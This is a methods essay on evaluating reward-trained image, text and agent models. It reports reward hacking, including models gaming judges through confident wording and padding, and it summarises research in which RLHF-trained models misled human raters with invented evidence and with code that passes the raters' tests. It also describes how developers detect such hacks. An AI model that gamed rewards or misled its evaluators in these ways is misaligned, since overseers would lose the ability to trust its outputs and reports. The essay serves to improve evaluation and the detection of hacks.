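A paper without an independent measure can still show readers what its models produce. This takes little extra work, because the team has already generated the outputs to score them, and readers may notice faults that nobody thought to measure. Yet Hutchinson and colleagues found that evaluations typically leave examples out.

Suppose an image generator trained on PickScore learns to use vivid colours and to put every subject in the same pose. PickScore scores one picture at a time, so it can't detect the repeated pose, and it might reward the colours. Anyone who sees a dozen pictures side by side will notice both.

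Padding in text is just as easy to see. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 experiment in which a model trained on upvotes from the question site StackExchange learned to write long answers of lower quality. Its reward would look like progress, but printing a few of its answers beside the starting model's would let readers judge whether the extra length added anything. A few samples would also have exposed the self-praise in Wang and colleagues' experiment with planted biases.

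### A protocol for samples and raters

Examples are weak evidence if the authors choose them. Even a model that usually fails on a prompt will probably succeed once in enough attempts, so its authors can nearly always find a good output to print. The following steps would prevent this and make human ratings easier to interpret:

1. Choose the prompts before training and publish the list, so that nobody can pick the ones on which the new method does well.
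2. Draw the outputs at random and show every output drawn.
3. Show several outputs per prompt from several checkpoints, including the starting model.
4. Hide from the raters which method produced each output, and shuffle the order.
5. Report the number of raters, prompts and judgements, and how often the raters agreed.
6. Publish the failures, including outputs that raters rejected and any exploit the team found during training.

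The more samples a paper shows, the rarer the faults readers can find. If 5% of outputs have a fault, 20 random samples will miss it 36% of the time, and it takes 59 samples to bring that chance below 5%. If an appendix shows twelve pictures without a fault, about a fifth of all outputs could still have it.

Several checkpoints are necessary because a hack can stay rare for a long time and then spread quickly. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on the training of an open-weight language model, describes this with a simple equation. If π is the share of outputs that show some behaviour, and g measures how much better those outputs score than the alternatives, then the log-odds of the behaviour, ln(π / (1 − π)), change at a rate proportional to g × π(1 − π). For the same g, this rate is about 25 times as high when π is 50% as when it is 1%. Reflection fitted the remaining constant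 on one run, and the equation then predicted whether training would increase or reduce a misbehaviour under different rewards. If the equation holds more widely, a checkpoint from shortly before the hack spreads can appear free of it even though the reward already favours it.

When the samples come from competing methods, authors should match the checkpoints by reward or by drift, as they would for scores.

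### What two image papers disclosed

In *Designing Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose a faster way to train image generators on a reward. Their appendix shows images for nine test prompts from three models trained on PickScore, one with the new method, one with DiffusionNFT, and one with GRPO-Guard, a refinement of Flow-GRPO. Xu and colleagues say the layout lets readers look for oversaturation and repetition "without selecting examples solely by reward".

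Taken literally, the phrase rules out only selection based solely on reward. It still allows for images picked by eye or partly by reward. The layout also shows only one image per method for each prompt, so readers can spot an oversaturated image but can't tell whether the model would produce nearly the same one again.

The human evaluation is better evidence. Eight people judged randomly generated images from a pool of 30 prompts without knowing which method had made each image. They considered visual quality, match to the prompt and aesthetic preference. The new method got 51.4% of the preferences, GRPO-Guard 29.4% and DiffusionNFT 19.2%.

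Xu and colleagues report these shares without the number of judgements, rater agreement or error bars. The shares are consistent with 720 judgements, which eight people would produce by judging 30 prompts on three criteria. If all 720 were independent, the new method's 22-point lead over GRPO-Guard would have a margin of error of about 6 points. But judgements of the same images tend to agree, so the formula for correlated judges applies here too. With a correlation of 0.3 among the 24 judgements on each prompt, the 720 carry as much information as 91 independent ones, and the margin grows to 18 points. With a correlation of 0.5, the margin slightly exceeds the lead. The new method probably produced the images that people liked best, but readers can't check how secure that result is.

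The panel's ranking may also disagree with the reward. Xu and colleagues describe their method as comparable on PickScore to DiffusionNFT and one other baseline, and better than the rest. If GRPO-Guard was among the rest, the panel ranked it and DiffusionNFT in the opposite order from PickScore.

The panel also didn't see images from the untrained model, so the shares can't show whether people prefer any of the three trained models to it. They may not, since in the GDRO user study the untrained generator got almost as many votes for general quality as the best trained one.

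Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Score Matching*, redesign four existing methods to raise the reward faster. For three of them, they show images for four prompts each, from both the baseline and the redesign, starting with the untrained model and then after every 50 rounds of training. They write that the examples are "not cherry-picked to highlight severe reward hacking in the baselines", and that they don't claim their own methods have any safeguard against it.

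The first statement, if accurate, rules out one unfair way of choosing examples, but it doesn't explain how Lee and colleagues did choose them, including those from their own models. The second usefully limits the paper's claim, though it is not evidence about the models. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their redesigns do not eliminate reward hacking, and they present the images only as an illustration that the higher rewards did not come from more aggressive hacking. Four prompts per comparison are enough for that purpose, but too few to test the claim.

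The series of checkpoints is more useful than either statement, because readers can look for where the pictures start to deteriorate. However, the redesigns gain reward faster, so two pictures from the same round generally come from models with different rewards. For the fourth method, Lee and colleagues show only their own model's images. The baseline's trained checkpoints were not public, and Lee and colleagues did not rerun it. They disclose this, but readers have nothing to compare the images with.

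### Rollout cards

Printing a few example outputs is less practical for agents because their runs are much longer. Masters and colleagues found no popular repository that shows failed runs beside the headline score. They propose that authors publish a rollout card with their results. The card would contain the record of the runs, the reporting rules used to score them, and a list of what each rule left out.

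The record includes the task, the state of the environment, every message and tool call with its result, the files the agent produced, the timing and the final status. Readers can open it without the software that ran the agent. Crashes and cancellations appear as ordinary entries, so they stay visible even if the scoring program ignores them.

For each reporting rule, Masters and colleagues give the code, settings and version where available. They also attach a "drops manifest", which lists the data the rule read, the runs it filtered out and the details it merged. In their example, a rule uses an agent's rewards but ignores how long each action took. The manifest lists this omission, so a reader interested in speed knows to go back to the full record. For a pass rate, the manifest would show whether crashed runs were left out of the denominator.

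Masters and colleagues' software logs which fields a scoring script reads, and others can check that part of the manifest by rerunning the script. They have to trust the authors about some other parts, such as which later analyses the omissions would affect.

When a run contains private or licensed material, the card lists the missing fields or rows with the reason, and labels what remains as a full, redacted or access-restricted trace, a derived view, or metadata only. This is a sensible way to handle privacy, but a card can follow the format and still be useless for detecting cheating, because a reader who gets only metadata can't examine the evidence.

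A record of the agent's actions may also not be enough. *BenchShield* (2026) examined 456 agent runs and found reward hacking in 314 of them, but the ordinary run records could almost never be used to tell whether an attempted exploit had earned the reward. Some attempts relied on a feature of the workspace that the grader did not use. Annotators could recognize these only because the reward records and the grader's output had been saved. A rollout card for a study of reward hacking should therefore include the grader's output for every run.

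### How one developer looked for hacks

A large training run produces far more rollouts than anyone can read. Reflection generated over 100 million in four weeks while training its Beam model with reinforcement learning, and it describes in some detail how it looked for hacks.

Reflection did much of the work before training. For command-line tasks, it gave an adversarial agent a list of known reward hacks, had the agent try to earn full marks without a correct solution, and discarded every task on which the agent succeeded. For office work, such as writing reports and spreadsheets, one judge applied the rubric and another decided whether the document achieved its purpose. When they disagreed, Reflection treated the task as possibly exploitable.

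During training on software tasks, the grader ran in a separate environment that the model could not alter directly. Reflection had also deleted the later project history, which could have revealed the solution. A model judge then examined each submission that passed the tests, and any it classed as a successful hack got zero reward. For mathematics and web search, Reflection limited answer length so that the model could not hedge by listing several answers.

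Reflection also reports some hacks that did occur. An early reward for factual questions had five levels, and a confident correct answer scored higher than a hedged one. The judge inferred confidence from the wording, and the model learned to exploit this. Reflection replaced it with a three-level reward that gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer. Developers should publish failures like this so that other teams using similar rewards can look for the same problem.

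The disclosure would be more informative if it included counts. Reflection's descriptions of the software, command-line and office tasks omit how many submissions the judges rejected as hacks and how often the judges were wrong, so a reader can't tell whether hacking was a minor problem or accounted for a large share of the apparent successes.

Even a full count of hacks from the training judge would be hard to interpret, because the judge's verdict is part of the reward. Training discourages the hacks that the judge catches and reinforces the ones it misses, so a falling count could mean less hacking or more hacking that the judge misses. People could get a better figure by checking a random sample of the submissions that the judge accepted. If they found 6 hacks in 300, they would estimate that about 2% of the accepted submissions were hacks. An outside test also helps, and Reflection commissioned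 one on reward hacking from Gray Swan.

### When raters are persuaded

Samples and blinded ratings expose reward hacking only if people can recognize a bad output. Wen and colleagues tested whether training on human feedback makes bad outputs harder to recognize, using two tasks with known answers. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

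Wen and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter language models on three rewards. Two were reward models for the question task, one fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments and the other to votes from Chatbot Arena. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they designed the reward to imitate how people had checked programs in a pilot study. They gave the reward to any program that passed the two easiest tests.

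The raters were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience. They judged outputs for 250 questions per task without knowing whether the model produced them before or after training. They had three minutes to judge an answer and ten to judge a program. They could consult the passage or run the code, and they earned more for correct judgements.

| Training reward | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
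|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' actual correctness barely improved. With the first reward, the raters did worse than random guessing. They spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. Between 71% and 90% of the raters got worse, depending on the reward, so a few gullible people didn't cause the decline.

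The trained models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their wrong programs were harder to read but often passed all of the rater's tests. In one case, only the trained model's program passed all of the rater's tests, although it passed 26.8% of the official tests and the starting model's program passed 58.3%. Printing both programs in a paper would have helped few readers judge which was better.

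Agreement between raters does not guarantee that they are right, because they can share a mistake. On the programming task, raters' judgements correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with the truth.

The numbers may not generalize, because the models were small, the time limits were short, and Wen and colleagues deliberately designed the programming reward to copy the raters' habits. The standard version of Llama 2, the question-answering model, also reads at most 4,096 tokens at a time, while the passages averaged about 5,000. Unless the researchers extended that limit, the model often lacked part of the text, and arguing better may have been easier to learn than answering better. But when they rewarded correctness itself, correctness improved and the models misled people far less often, so the flawed rewards seem to be at least part of the cause.

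Approval rates can mislead in a paper that compares methods if raters make more mistakes on one method's outputs than on another's. Suppose two methods are each right half the time, and raters approve 80% of the correct outputs from both. Suppose raters also approve 30% of the first method's wrong outputs and 48% of the second's, which are roughly the rates for programs before and after training. The overall approval rates will then be 55% and 64%, a 9-point lead for the second method even though the two are equally accurate.

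Authors can include some questions with known answers and report how often raters approved wrong outputs from each method. Where no answer key exists, they can have several people judge a subset of the outputs without a time limit, which is how the creators of the question set established its correct answers.
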